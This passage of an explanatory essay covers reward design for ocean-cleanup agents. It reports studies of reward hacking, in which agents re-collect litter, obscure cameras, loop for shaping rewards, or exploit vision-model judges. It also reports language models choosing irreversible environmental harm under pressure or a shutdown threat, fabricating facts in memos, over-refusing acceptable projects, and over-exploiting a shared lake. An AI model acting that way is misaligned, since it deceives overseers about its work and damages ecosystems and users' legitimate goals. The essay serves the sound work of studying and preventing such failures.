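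| Evolution strategies | 1,000 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 5 | not given | 27 |
| Evolution strategies | 50 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 58 | 11 |
| PPO | 50 | 38 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 19 | 15 |
| PPO, distributional critic | 50 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 43 | 15 |
| The same, worst quarter only | 50 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 55 | 15 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing fewer cells per decision. The old method did best on the most threatened species once it chose 50 cells at a time instead of 1,000, though it took three times as long to train as PPO.

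Quintero Ossa and colleagues write that the tail-risk objective improved no metric, but their results are more mixed. It left fewer species Near Threatened and Vulnerable than the same critic without it, but two more Endangered. Each row comes from a single training run, and the tail-risk run used twice as many episodes per update, so these differences may mean little. More importantly, the species counts were identical when they tested each trained policy on ten different disturbance patterns. The simulated disturbances were too mild to produce a tail of bad outcomes, so training on the worst quarter was nearly the same as training on everything. A designer who wants a cautious cleanup agent needs a simulator with storms, migrations and die-offs before a cautious objective can make a difference.

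By contrast, in an older experiment an ordinary objective produced caution. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, trained an agent to manage a simulated ecosystem slowly approaching a tipping point. The reward was the benefit from the ecosystem minus a penalty that grew with the square of the effort. Without action, an environmental stress rose from 0.19 until the ecosystem collapsed at about 0.215. Recovery then required lowering the stress to 0.165, well below its starting level.

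A rule of thumb that exactly offset the yearly decline kept the ecosystem close to its tipping point, and random events eventually pushed it past that point in most of the 100 simulations. The agent spent heavily at the start to move the ecosystem away from the tipping point, and was ahead on reward by about step 200. Its reward had no term for precaution, and it avoided the tipping point only because the simulator included one and collapse greatly reduced the reward. In three simulations, however, the ecosystem degraded so far that the cost of rescue exceeded the benefit, and the agent gave up. Abandoning the ecosystem in that situation is correct under a plain benefit-minus-cost reward. A group that would never accept this needs to set a minimum for the ecosystem's condition and apply it early, because a limit is little help once no affordable policy can meet it.

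In the same paper, an agent learned to set fishing quotas. The known best policy is to stop fishing when the stock is below a certain level and catch everything above that level. The agent earned almost the maximum while keeping slightly more fish in the water. For Argentine hake, whose stocks fell between 1986 and 2014, it would have set lower quotas than the real ones and eventually closed the fishery, though nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered.

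### Precaution for and against cleaning

A worst-case objective is one way to formalize the precautionary approach, but the action it selects depends on which harms the designer includes. Suppose cleaning could score anywhere from −20 to +10, depending on how many neuston it kills. If leaving the litter scores 0 by convention, an agent maximizing its worst-case score will leave it. If the designer also models the harm the litter does, and leaving it could score anywhere from −30 to 0, the agent will clean. A reviewer should therefore check that the designer has modelled uncertainty about the effects of inaction too.

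Starting small is another form of precaution, but the dispute over seabed mining shows how it can go wrong. Impossible Metals calls its approach "truly precautionary" because it could collect few nodules at first and more as it learned about the effects. The Deep Sea Mining Campaign, which opposes the industry, objects that only long-term studies would reveal those effects, and that by then commercial mining might have made them irreversible. The company's argument works if evidence of harm appears before mining expands. The same condition applies to enlarging a cleanup fleet in steps.

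### Whether every policy sets a price anyway

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue against relying on this hypothesis because weighted sums miss some trade-offs and no single number can represent a strict priority order. An agent that learns about each value separately can also adapt quickly when people change how they weigh the values, while an agent trained only on the total has to learn again.

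Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a rule for combining several rewards is equivalent to a weighted sum if an ordinary reward, one that depends only on the current state and action, ranks all policies in the same order as the rule does. Limits, strict priorities, pass-or-fail targets and worst-score rules can't be written as weighted sums, except in trivial cases.

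The natural reply is that every policy implies a trade-off, whether or not its designer states one. The harbour that allowed four deaths per trip ended up with λ hovering around 5, so in effect it gave up 5 kilograms of litter to prevent one more death. Skalse and Abate concede that any fixed deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. For edge work, the reward could be 1 for each action that matches the edge-work policy and 0 for any other. But training rarely finds the best policy, and this reward ranks imperfect ones badly. A vessel that copied edge work nearly all the time and then ploughed through the seagrass would outscore one that stayed in port.

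A fixed penalty and a limit also lead to different behaviour when conditions change. Suppose the harbour replaces its limit with a fixed penalty of 7 kilograms of litter per death. The vessel works slowly, because going fast gains only 5 kilograms per additional death. Then a storm doubles the litter, so going fast gains 10 kilograms per additional death, and the vessel speeds up and kills ten animals a trip. Under the limit, the average stays at four deaths a trip and the implied penalty doubles. The fixed penalty is better if the harbour would accept more deaths to deal with more litter, and the limit is better if the animals can't withstand more deaths however much litter there is.

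In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out the exact conditions a goal must satisfy for a single reward function to capture it. One condition is independence: a preference between two options shouldn't reverse when each is mixed with the same third option. A limit on expected deaths can violate this. With a limit of five, a plan that collects 50 kilograms and kills five animals is preferred to one that collects 100 kilograms and kills six, because the second exceeds the limit. If a coin toss decides whether the agent carries out its plan or stays in port, the first plan averages 25 kilograms and 2.5 deaths, and the second averages 50 kilograms and three deaths. Both are now within the limit, so the preference reverses to the plan that collects more.

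This seems most useful as a test of what the harbour's managers meant, though some people will take it as a sign that such limits are irrational. If six deaths in one trip would be a disaster, tossing a coin beforehand doesn't make them acceptable, and the limit should apply to every trip instead of the average. If six deaths are only slightly worse than five, a penalty would do instead of a hard limit.

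Training several policies before fixing the weights would help the harbour group find out which it meant. Its members could then debate whether they prefer a vessel that collects 60 kilograms and kills two animals or one that collects 100 kilograms and kills ten, instead of debating the value of λ.

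## Learning the objective from people and language models

The harbour group can compare two finished policies, but a reward function must cover thousands of comparisons that nobody will ever see. If no member can write down how many kilograms of litter are worth one dead crab, the designer has to infer that number. The designer can infer it from answers to well-chosen questions, the reward somebody has already written, the state in which people have kept the harbour, and the judgement of a language model.

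### Asking about changes instead of importance

A designer can't use the answers people give when asked to rate the importance of biodiversity from 0 to 10. Most people will say something like 9, but that rating doesn't refer to any particular amount of biodiversity, so nobody can trade it off against an amount of litter. One person who says 9 may be picturing the extinction of a species, and another the loss of a few metres of seagrass.

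Decision analysts use swing weighting instead. They list the worst and best levels that each objective could reach under the policies on offer, and ask people to imagine a season in which everything is at its worst. Each person picks the objective they would most like to move to its best level and gives that move, or swing, 100 points. They then score the other swings against it. One resident might answer like this:

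| Objective | Worst | Best | Points for the swing | Points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living seagrass | 40 ha | 46 ha | 100 | 16.7 per hectare |
| Animals the vessels kill | 200 | 20 | 60 | 0.33 per animal |
| Litter left behind | 900 kg | 100 kg | 40 | 0.05 per kilogram |

The last column gives the exchange rates for the reward. For this resident, one animal is worth about 6.7 kilograms of litter, and a hectare of seagrass is worth 50 animals. The vessel in the previous section gained 5 kilograms of litter for each extra animal death when it went fast, so under these weights it should go slowly.

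Suppose engineers then find that no policy can bring the seagrass above 43 hectares. This halves the swing to three hectares, so a resident who values every hectare equally should now give it 50 points. But a resident who considered only the importance of seagrass would have no reason to change the answer. If the designer spread the old 100 points over three hectares, a hectare would be worth 100 animals instead of 50, even though the residents' values had not changed.

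Reading the implied trades back to people helps. If a resident's answers imply letting the vessels kill 50 more animals to save a hectare, and the resident would never accept that, they have to revise their answers. Using fixed points per unit also assumes that the first hectare matters as much as the last, which the designer can check by asking about half of the swing. Swing weighting produces weights for a sum, so the designer has to ask separately about a hard limit on deaths if the group wants one.

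The ecologists' role is to estimate the worst and best levels. In a common procedure, each ecologist privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate, reads the others' anonymous answers, discusses the differences and then estimates again. The private first round keeps a senior colleague's figure from influencing everyone else's. Fishers and boat owners may also know facts that should inform these estimates, such as where eels gather in autumn. Factual knowledge doesn't give anyone's points extra weight, because the group had to decide at the start whose values count.

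Averaging the points can hide a disagreement. Suppose a boat owner gives 100 points to seagrass, 20 to animals and 60 to litter, which makes an animal worth about 1.5 kilograms. The average of the two people's points makes it worth about 3.6 kilograms. That is below 5, so the vessel speeds up, and the resident is overruled without any discussion. It would be better to show the group that the two sets of answers lead to different speeds.

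### Treating a written reward as evidence

These questions cover only what somebody thought to ask about. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for handling what designers fail to anticipate. In its example, a designer named Alice expects her robot to encounter grass and dirt paths, so she rewards it for reaching a target quickly and for keeping off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and it may drive straight through if it takes the reward literally.

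Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wanted in the setting she had in mind. It assumes that she was more likely to write a reward if that reward led to good behaviour there:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp( β E[ w* · φ(ξ) ] )

The weights Alice wrote are w̃, the weights she wants are w*, and the training setting is M̃. The robot takes a route ξ in that setting when it follows w̃, φ(ξ) counts what the route crosses, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns the formula into a probability for each possible w*. No route in the training setting crosses lava, so the weight on lava has no effect on the formula, and a large penalty for lava remains as plausible as it was before Alice wrote anything.

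The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose a designer wrote a vessel's reward for a basin with a bare mud floor, and the vessel now works near seagrass. The weight on each metre of seagrass crossed could be −5, 0 or +5, all equally likely. A direct route collects litter worth 10 and crosses four metres of seagrass, while a detour collects litter worth 7 and crosses none. If the vessel plans with the average weight of 0, it takes the direct route. If it plans with the worst plausible weight of −5, the direct route scores −10 and it takes the detour.

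Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. When lava had its own label in the robot's data, the cautious robot reliably avoided it. When two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave conflicting readings, the robot went to the target that both sensors detected.

In a harder version, each square was described by 50 raw numbers, with no label for lava. The method still worked well if the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. Every approach did much worse if a program first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for the target. Cleanup vessels usually classify objects first too. If a detector has already labelled a clump of weed as a plastic bag, the reward is calculated for a plastic bag, without the uncertainty that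 an unfamiliar object should add.

The method needs an accurate record of the training setting. If the simulator contained seagrass but the designer forgot to penalise damage to it, the method would infer that seagrass doesn't matter. It also assumes that the written reward produces approximately optimal behaviour in training (*Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018). *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by having them write a separate reward for each of several environments, then inferring what those rewards have in common. A designer could then write one reward for the open basin and another for the seagrass, without finding weights that suit both.

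A robot that is cautious about everything new will also avoid things it should approach. A cleanup vessel might leave a type of abandoned net that it had never seen in training, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their own robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to fixing this. A harbour vessel could simply send a photograph to the staff and wait for a reply.

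### Reading preferences from the state of the harbour

People also reveal preferences through what they have left intact. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Nobody has told the robot to avoid breaking the vase, but someone has been walking around the room and the vase is still whole, so that person probably took care not to break it.

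Their algorithm considers possible rewards θ for the person and asks how likely each one makes the present state s₀. To do this, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have ended there, and then chooses the θ that makes s₀ most likely. The robot maximises this inferred reward plus λ times the reward its designer wrote. Shah and colleagues compared this with three alternatives in small simulated worlds:

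| Test | Written reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare a vase on the route | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Spare a moving toy train | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Harvest apples without instructions | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Keep a train running, using up batteries | fails | fails | fails | passes |
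| Spare a vase the person never went near | fails | passes | passes | fails |

The agent penalized for any change broke the moving train to keep it in one place. The battery test is the "hard" version, in which the written reward omits the train. Relative reachability failed this test because it counts a used battery as damage, while the new method inferred that the person wanted the train to run. The last failure occurs when the robot knows where the person started. It learns nothing from an intact vase if the person was never likely to break it.

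That failure is the normal case for a wild seabed. Nobody arranged an offshore reef, and few people have had the chance to break it, so its good condition is weak evidence of what people want. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air, which people want but did not put there, so the algorithm would not infer the preference. The good condition of a seagrass bed beside a busy marina is stronger evidence, because boats could easily have torn it up.

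A polluted site causes a worse problem because the inferred reward tends to rate the starting state as the best one. The algorithm assumes that the person was working towards that state. Suppose a designer is 90% sure that people dislike litter in the harbour. The chance of finding the harbour full of litter after 20 years is 5% if they dislike it and 60% if they don't care. By Bayes' rule, finding it full of litter lowers the 90% to 43%. With no written reward to offset this, a vessel using this inference might leave the litter alone.

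Litter drifts into the harbour from upstream, and each boat owner may want clean water but leave the work to others, so it is a mistake to treat the harbour as the work of one person who got what they wanted. The method is safer when a designer restricts it to objects that people clearly placed. A row of oyster cages or a scientist's instruments on the seabed may look like litter on camera, but their neat spacing and recent maintenance are good evidence that somebody wants them there.

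### Language models that write rewards

Language models are trained on a lot of text about what people care about, so a designer might use one to write the reward function. *Eureka* (2023) is the best-known system of this kind. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a coding model takes the simulator's source code and a task description as input and writes a reward function as a program. The system trains agents on that reward, then prompts the model with a summary of the training statistics to write a better version. The rewards matched or beat those of human experts in 24 of 29 simulated tasks, including every task in one suite and 15 of 20 that tested dexterity. Most correlated only weakly with the human rewards, so the model wasn't just copying familiar designs.

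The hard part for a cleanup agent is choosing between versions of the reward program. Writing the program is unlikely to be the main difficulty, because models have become much better at coding since *Eureka*, which used GPT-4. When a robot hand has to spin a pen, anyone can see which version works. But if the search for a vessel's reward favours whichever version leads to the most kilograms of waste collected, a version that penalises crossing seagrass will lose to one that doesn't, even if the language model included the penalty in its first draft.

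The simulator also limits the result, because a model that read the code of the HIVEX plastic task would find no living things to protect. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that methods like *Eureka* need a full training run of thousands of updates for each revision, which nobody could do with a real boat in a harbour.

Other systems keep people more involved. According to *Weights or Skills?*, Text2Reward revises its programs in response to human comments, and matched or beat expert-written rewards on most of 17 tasks. *Reward-Zero* (2026) lists remaining problems with rewards from language, including hidden biases, words that don't match what the robot observes, and the need for checks against reward hacking. A language model therefore seems more useful as a critic of a reward than as its sole author. It can list what the reward leaves out, and the harbour group can decide which omissions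 matter.

### Green attitudes and harmful choices

A language model can also plan directly, choosing which cove to clean next or whether to lift a net, and its own leanings then affect the water. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, gave 31 models the same 17 statements about the environment that 2,552 people in Germany had responded to in a national survey. Nineteen models scored greener than the average respondent on both feelings and beliefs, and four scored less green on both.

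These attitudes shifted with what users said about themselves. In a test of three models, a statement such as "I am a CFO" moved the answers by an average of 0.7 to 1.9 points on scales from 0 to 10. Monetary valuations were even less stable. The same model's valuation of ecosystems could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question asked for an answer in billions or trillions. A designer who asks a language model what a hectare of seagrass is worth could run into the same problem, so swing weighting still needs people.

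Stated preferences may not predict choices either. In *Bioalignment*, Northen and Wang (2026) measured whether ten models favoured biological or synthetic solutions to engineering problems, and shifted two small models towards biological solutions by training them on scientific papers. Later that year they wrote that nobody had validated this measure as a predictor of behaviour, and that it had predicted the wrong direction for one model.

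*Beyond the greenwash* (2026) tested decisions more directly. Models faced 40 scenarios at each of six levels of pressure. In 22 of the scenarios, one option did irreversible harm for a quick gain, while another was good for everyone involved. The table shows how often an open model, Qwen3-30B, chose the harmful option in those 22 scenarios, before and after extra training on texts about how human and ecosystem welfare depend on each other.

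| Pressure in the instructions | Original model | Light training | Medium training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A performance target | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One metric as the only goal | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat of being shut down | 14% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Ignore side effects | 64% | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| Maximum | 77% | 5% | 18% | 32% |

A test without pressure would have found nothing wrong with the original model. For a vessel, the fifth row is probably the most relevant, because a harbour manager in a hurry could easily write "just get the litter and don't worry about the rest". When the original model was allowed to reason in writing, its harmful choices under maximum pressure rose to 91%, though about half of the answers in that format were cut off and needed a forced choice.

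The count was 17 scenarios for the original model and one for the lightly trained model, a difference that is hard to dismiss even from a single run. The finding that heavier training works less well is less certain, because the summary scores of the three trained versions differed by only 0.082, and updating the software that ran the original model changed its score by 0.054.

Northen and Wang also tested 21 commercially available models. The models' average rates of harmful choices across the pressure levels ranged from 0% to 93%. Two Claude models scored zero, but the researchers had used Claude models to help write the scenarios, which they acknowledge could favour that family. A score of zero also doesn't show that a model would resist stronger pressure.

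### Training on how ecosystems work

*Teach reality, not ethics* (Northen and Wang, 2026), a companion paper, describes the training method. The later version of the training text includes 934 documents, each based on a real scientific paper, about how people and AI systems depend on living things and what is lost when damage is permanent. In a test where models divided a quota between harmful and harmless sources, training reduced Llama-3.3-70B's harmful decisions from 70 out of 300 to none. However, the trained model still chose harm 64% of the time in the multiple-choice scenarios at the two highest levels of pressure, a problem the quota test alone would have missed.

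To find out whether any thoughtful text would have the same effect, the researchers trained a smaller model on documents of similar length and style with the ecology removed. Before training, the smaller model chose the option that was good for all sides in 55% of 40 scenarios. Training on the ecological text raised this to 83%, while training on the control text lowered it to 43%. The ecological text also didn't teach models to sacrifice people. When the only way to feed hungry children was to draw on an ecologically damaging source, the trained models tested on this choice fed them at every level of pressure.

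In the most realistic test, a model acted as a risk analyst at a lender and had to approve or decline building and fishing projects whose descriptions never named the ecological harm. Without pressure, the original Qwen3.6-27B declined 99% of the 27 bad projects. When the instructions made loan volume its only measure of performance and threatened to shut it down, it declined 16%, while the trained version declined 72%. When the instructions also told the models to sound green but follow the numbers, the original declined 4% and the trained version 53%.

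Given a description of stiff, branching orange and white "bushes" from a deep bank, the original model identified them in its memo as probably coral but approved the trawler anyway, citing its target. More ecological knowledge alone would not have changed that decision. Judges found invented facts, such as consultations that never took place, in about a quarter of the trained model's responses, compared with a sixth of the original's. Excessive caution about acceptable projects was also three times as common in the trained model. The experiment had no control text for a model of this size, so some of the improvement could come from extra training of any kind.

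### Sharing a lake, and sharing the trash

A fleet of planners can together cause harm that is no single planner's goal. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Cooperate or Collapse* using GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. If the lake starts full, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses.

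Most models emptied the lake, or an equivalent pasture or river, within a few months. GPT-4o, the best model, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53% of runs. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by 22% more. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount extended survival by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues present this as moral reasoning of the "what if everybody did that?" kind, but the reminder also included the sustainable amount, so it may have helped just as much with the arithmetic.

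Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing experiment in their *Reproducibility Study* and got the same pattern of successes and failures. They then added a version closer to cleanup, in which the agents share a house where trash accumulates, and removing it takes each of them time and money. The mathematics is the same as in the fishing game. Of the 11 models that played both games, three lasted 12 months in every fishing run and eight did in every trash run. Agents in the house also discussed taking turns, which they never did at the lake.

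This is encouraging for cleanup, but it also means the wording of a task can matter more than its structure. A fleet that has to limit its damage to a seagrass bed faces both games at once, because its members must work together to remove litter while making sparing use of the bed's capacity to recover. A prompt that mentions only the litter could lead them to cooperate on removing it without limiting their damage to the bed.

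The models in these two studies are old, and the lake is far simpler than a harbour. In *Kant-Q* (2026), basic learning programs with no language ability kept the same lake alive for all 12 months. But *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) suggests that better arithmetic may not be enough. Its agents wrote rules for their fishery that would have saved the group, then voted them down. A harbour should therefore set the fleet's total limit on damage itself instead of leaving the vessels to negotiate one.

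### What reaches the vessel

These experiments gave language models written scenarios that included the relevant facts. None put a model in charge of a boat, where it would depend on a detector for those facts. The lending model could recognise coral because somebody had described the branches and their colour. If the detector reports only "object, 12 kilograms, 80% likely to be litter", even the most protective model would lack the details it needs to recognise coral.

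If the language model writes the reward instead of planning, its dispositions don't pass to the vessel. The steering policy may be a network of a few thousand parameters that learns only from the terms in the reward, not from any text about coral. A language model that declines every bad loan could still write a reward with no penalty for crossing seagrass if the simulator has no variable for seagrass. A useful experiment would give models the same harbour and simulator code with increasingly impatient instructions, and record which ecological terms disappear from the rewards they write.

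## How proxy rewards fail in physical environments

A reward that keeps its terms for seagrass, turtles and everything else the harbour group asked for is still a proxy, and training tends to produce behaviour that scores well on a proxy without serving its purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of this and other surprising behaviour, many of them told by the researchers involved. Most published cases come from games and simulations, with a few from physical machines, so applying them to a cleanup vessel is partly guesswork, though their causes carry over better than their details.

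### Paying for each item collected

A reward of 1 point per item favours light scraps over heavy nets. Suppose a vessel can spend an hour either catching 60 foam fragments that weigh 30 grams altogether or working one 40-kilogram net loose from a piling. It earns 60 points for the foam and 1 for the net. Rewarding each item also encourages breakage, since a foam box is worth 1 point whole and 200 points if the propeller chops it into 200 pieces. Rewarding by the kilogram would favour the net, but it would also reward the vessel for scooping up waterlogged driftwood.

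A cleanup agent rewarded for each piece of litter it collects can earn more by putting litter back in the water and collecting it again. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, retell the story of a governor of Delhi who paid a bounty for dead cobras, until people began breeding cobras to collect it. The story may not be true, but researchers have seen programs do much the same. Dharna and colleagues describe teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some units' shields slowly recover, so the agents waited and damaged the shields again instead of destroying the units.

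A vessel rewarded for the debris it collects could learn to collect the same debris twice without planning to. If it overfills its net, loses half the debris in its wake and picks it up again, it receives the reward for that half twice, and training reinforces the behavior that led to the extra reward.

Counting the litter left in the water exposes both breakage and re-release. Suppose a harbour holds 1,000 pieces, 100 more drift in each day, and the vessel reports collecting 300 a day for five days. Nothing should be left. If a survey finds 900 pieces, the vessel has removed only 600, and the other 900 it reported were repeats, fragments or mistakes. Rewarding the vessel for what harbour staff weigh on the quay, instead of what enters the net, would take away most of the incentive to break up or re-release litter.

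### Fooling the sensor

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess. It could close its eyes or cover the mess with something opaque. A year later, researchers had a similar problem with an actual system, a robotic claw they were training to grasp objects. A person judged the attempts from a single camera view. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the claw ended up between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The team fixed this by adding visual depth cues.

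*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reproduces a faulty sensor in simulation. When the robot moves fast enough and makes hard enough contact, the fault adds ten times the contact force to its reward. An agent trained with the fault did worse on the original measure than one trained without it.

A cleanup vessel could increase its reward by accidentally obscuring its camera's view. Suppose it loses 5 points for every animal the camera detects near the hull, and the camera detects ten an hour in clear water but only two when the vessel runs close to the bottom and its thrusters stir up mud. Running close to the bottom then reduces the penalty by 40 points an hour, although just as many animals are there. The vessel's log would show fewer animals and murkier pictures at the same time. A second camera on a pier, which the vessel can't affect, would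 show whether the animals had really gone.

Designers increasingly use vision models to assign rewards from images, and policies can exploit these models' mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) shows a model built for robotics giving full marks to a real robot's run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of lying on it. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained on rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro quickly learned behaviour that the models scored as successful when it was not. Both models are old now, and newer ones presumably make fewer mistakes, but training will still reward policies that exploit the ones that remain.

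The clearest evidence from a physical robot comes from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*. They trained policies in simulation to open a cabinet's middle drawer, then ran them on a real robot arm. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

| Reward used in training | Opened the middle drawer | Opened a different drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| A vision model, Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
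| Actual task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with a correction | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The second row looks good if judged only by success rate. The vision model had also passed the usual check, scoring a random success from the simulation higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But when the failure was a wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

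Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training penalises a policy for straying from its starting point, the best policy changes the frequency p of each outcome o according to its reward r:

p_new(o) ∝ p_old(o) × exp( λ r(o) )

Suppose a seabed robot starts by lifting litter in 10% of attempts, a living sponge in another 10%, and nothing in the remaining 80%. The vision model scores these outcomes at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, respectively. With the training strength λ set to 2, litter rises to 29% of attempts and sponges to 24%. The robot lifts more sponges because, although a sponge scores below litter, it scores far above an empty gripper, which was the usual result.

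The correction in the last row rescores each attempt on altered images that show every object not named in the instruction in its original place. If the agent moves the wrong drawer, the altered images still show that drawer where it started, so the move earns no extra reward. A designer could do the same with sponges in a simulated harbour. In a real harbour, someone would have to count wrong pickups separately from correct ones.

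### Rewards that pay for going round in circles

Designers often add shaping rewards, which are small rewards for intermediate steps, because an agent reaches the real goal too rarely to learn from it. The best-known failure comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score points for hitting targets along the course. In 2016, researchers used that score as the reward. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the trained boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race. It scored about 20% more than human players, even though it caught fire and crashed into other boats.

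*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate goal can lead an agent to pursue that goal instead of the final one. In its example, the final goal gives a reward of M and the intermediate goal gives M/20. After reaching the final goal, the agent has to spend a very long time in a state with little reward, so staying at the intermediate goal earns more on average.

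A cleanup vessel could face the same choice. Suppose it receives a reward of 0.5 for each step it spends within two metres of litter and 10 for each piece it collects. The pieces lie far apart, so reaching and collecting each one takes 45 steps, the last five of them within two metres. Collecting litter then earns 12.5 per 45 steps, or about 0.28 per step, while staying beside one bottle without collecting it earns 0.5 per step for as long as the episode lasts.

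There is a good remedy for this. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), such as a number that rises as the vessel nears litter, and pays only for changes in it:

F = γ Φ(s_next) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where Φ is the potential, regardless of what the vessel does in between. Circling therefore gains nothing, and hovering at a positive potential slightly reduces the total because γ is below 1. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged, with the potential set to zero at the end of an episode.

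Novelty bonuses can also trap an agent, and the remedy doesn't cover these bonuses because they depend on what the agent has seen before. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent playing Pokémon Red that earned reward for screens unlike any it had seen. It left the starting room, reached a spot with animated water, moving flowers and passers-by, and stayed there. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem. Real water also changes constantly in appearance, so a vessel with a camera and a curiosity bonus, like the one in HIVEX's training settings, might earn high reward just by watching waves break on a jetty.

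Loops of this kind are easy to spot on a map of the vessel's track but much harder to see in a graph of total reward, which keeps rising. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging real task measures separately from the reward.

### Variables the reward leaves out

When a reward has no term for something the agent controls, the agent can push it to an extreme for a slight gain elsewhere. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describes a simulated humanoid robot that learned to walk on rough ground after he removed the penalty for twisting its waist. The waist then stayed at its 45-degree limit on every step. The problem was not visible in the statistics, where the twisted robot earned more reward than the corrected version (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%).

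Suppose a vessel can lower its net to anywhere between 0.2 metres and 1 metre, and each extra metre brings in litter worth 1 point. If the reward has no term for depth, the net stays at 1 metre and catches fish larvae along with the litter. Bora recommends a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a preferred setting. For a net at depth q with a preferred depth of 0.2 metres, the penalty is μ(q − 0.2)². With μ at 2, the best depth is 0.45 metres. With μ at 0.5, the penalty is too weak and the net still goes to 1 metre. To find variables like this, a reviewer can list everything the vessel controls and look for settings that stay at a limit.

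A reward term may not produce the intended behaviour if it is nearly flat around its target. Bora's robot earned exp(−v²/0.25) for standing still, where v was its drift in metres per second. At a drift of 0.2, the reward was still 0.85 of its maximum, so the robot kept creeping forward. A penalty proportional to speed cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04. A vessel rewarded in the same way for holding its position beside a nesting bank could creep towards the nests.

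Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. A constraint limits how high all the attributes can go together, as when they compete for the same space or money. If the robot optimises its objective until the state of the world stops changing, every attribute left out falls to its lowest possible value.

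In a simple model of a lagoon, x is the amount of clean water and y the amount of seagrass. Their total value is x + y, and x² + y² can be at most 100. The lagoon starts at about x = 2 and y = 9.8, with a value of 11.8. A robot rewarded only for x keeps increasing it along the limit, which reduces y. The value rises to 14.1 when x and y are equal, then falls to 10 when all the seagrass is gone. Because the value rises for more than half of the gain in clean water, an early trial would have supported the incomplete reward.

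A second theorem gives the conditions under which any incomplete objective is guaranteed to cause the loss. Increasing any attribute must eventually become impossible or no longer worthwhile, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low, and the robot must keep optimising indefinitely. In practice, removing litter can also help seagrass, as when a robot lifts a net off a bed. The theorem is most relevant once a fleet has collected the easy litter and can get more only by disturbing something.

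Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. One is to hold every omitted attribute constant, which is hard when nobody has listed them. The other is to keep revising the objective to cover whatever people care about most in the current state. Revision guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check, so a yearly review would be too late for a fleet that can strip a cove in a week.

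### Shores that only looked clean

People have made the same mistake without any learning program. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 40 million litres of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. Crews washed many shores with high-pressure water at up to about 60°C. The washing worked when judged by visible oil, the obvious measure of progress.

Crews left some oiled stretches unwashed for comparison, at the request of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. On the washed shores, the hot water killed much of the rockweed, mussels and other life that had survived the oil. Over the next few years, life generally came back faster on the unwashed oiled shores. The jets also flushed fine sediment out of gravel beaches, and in 2002 researchers still found fewer clams where crews had washed. In 2001, government scientists dug pits on 91 beaches and still found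 oil at more than half of them, much of it below the surface.

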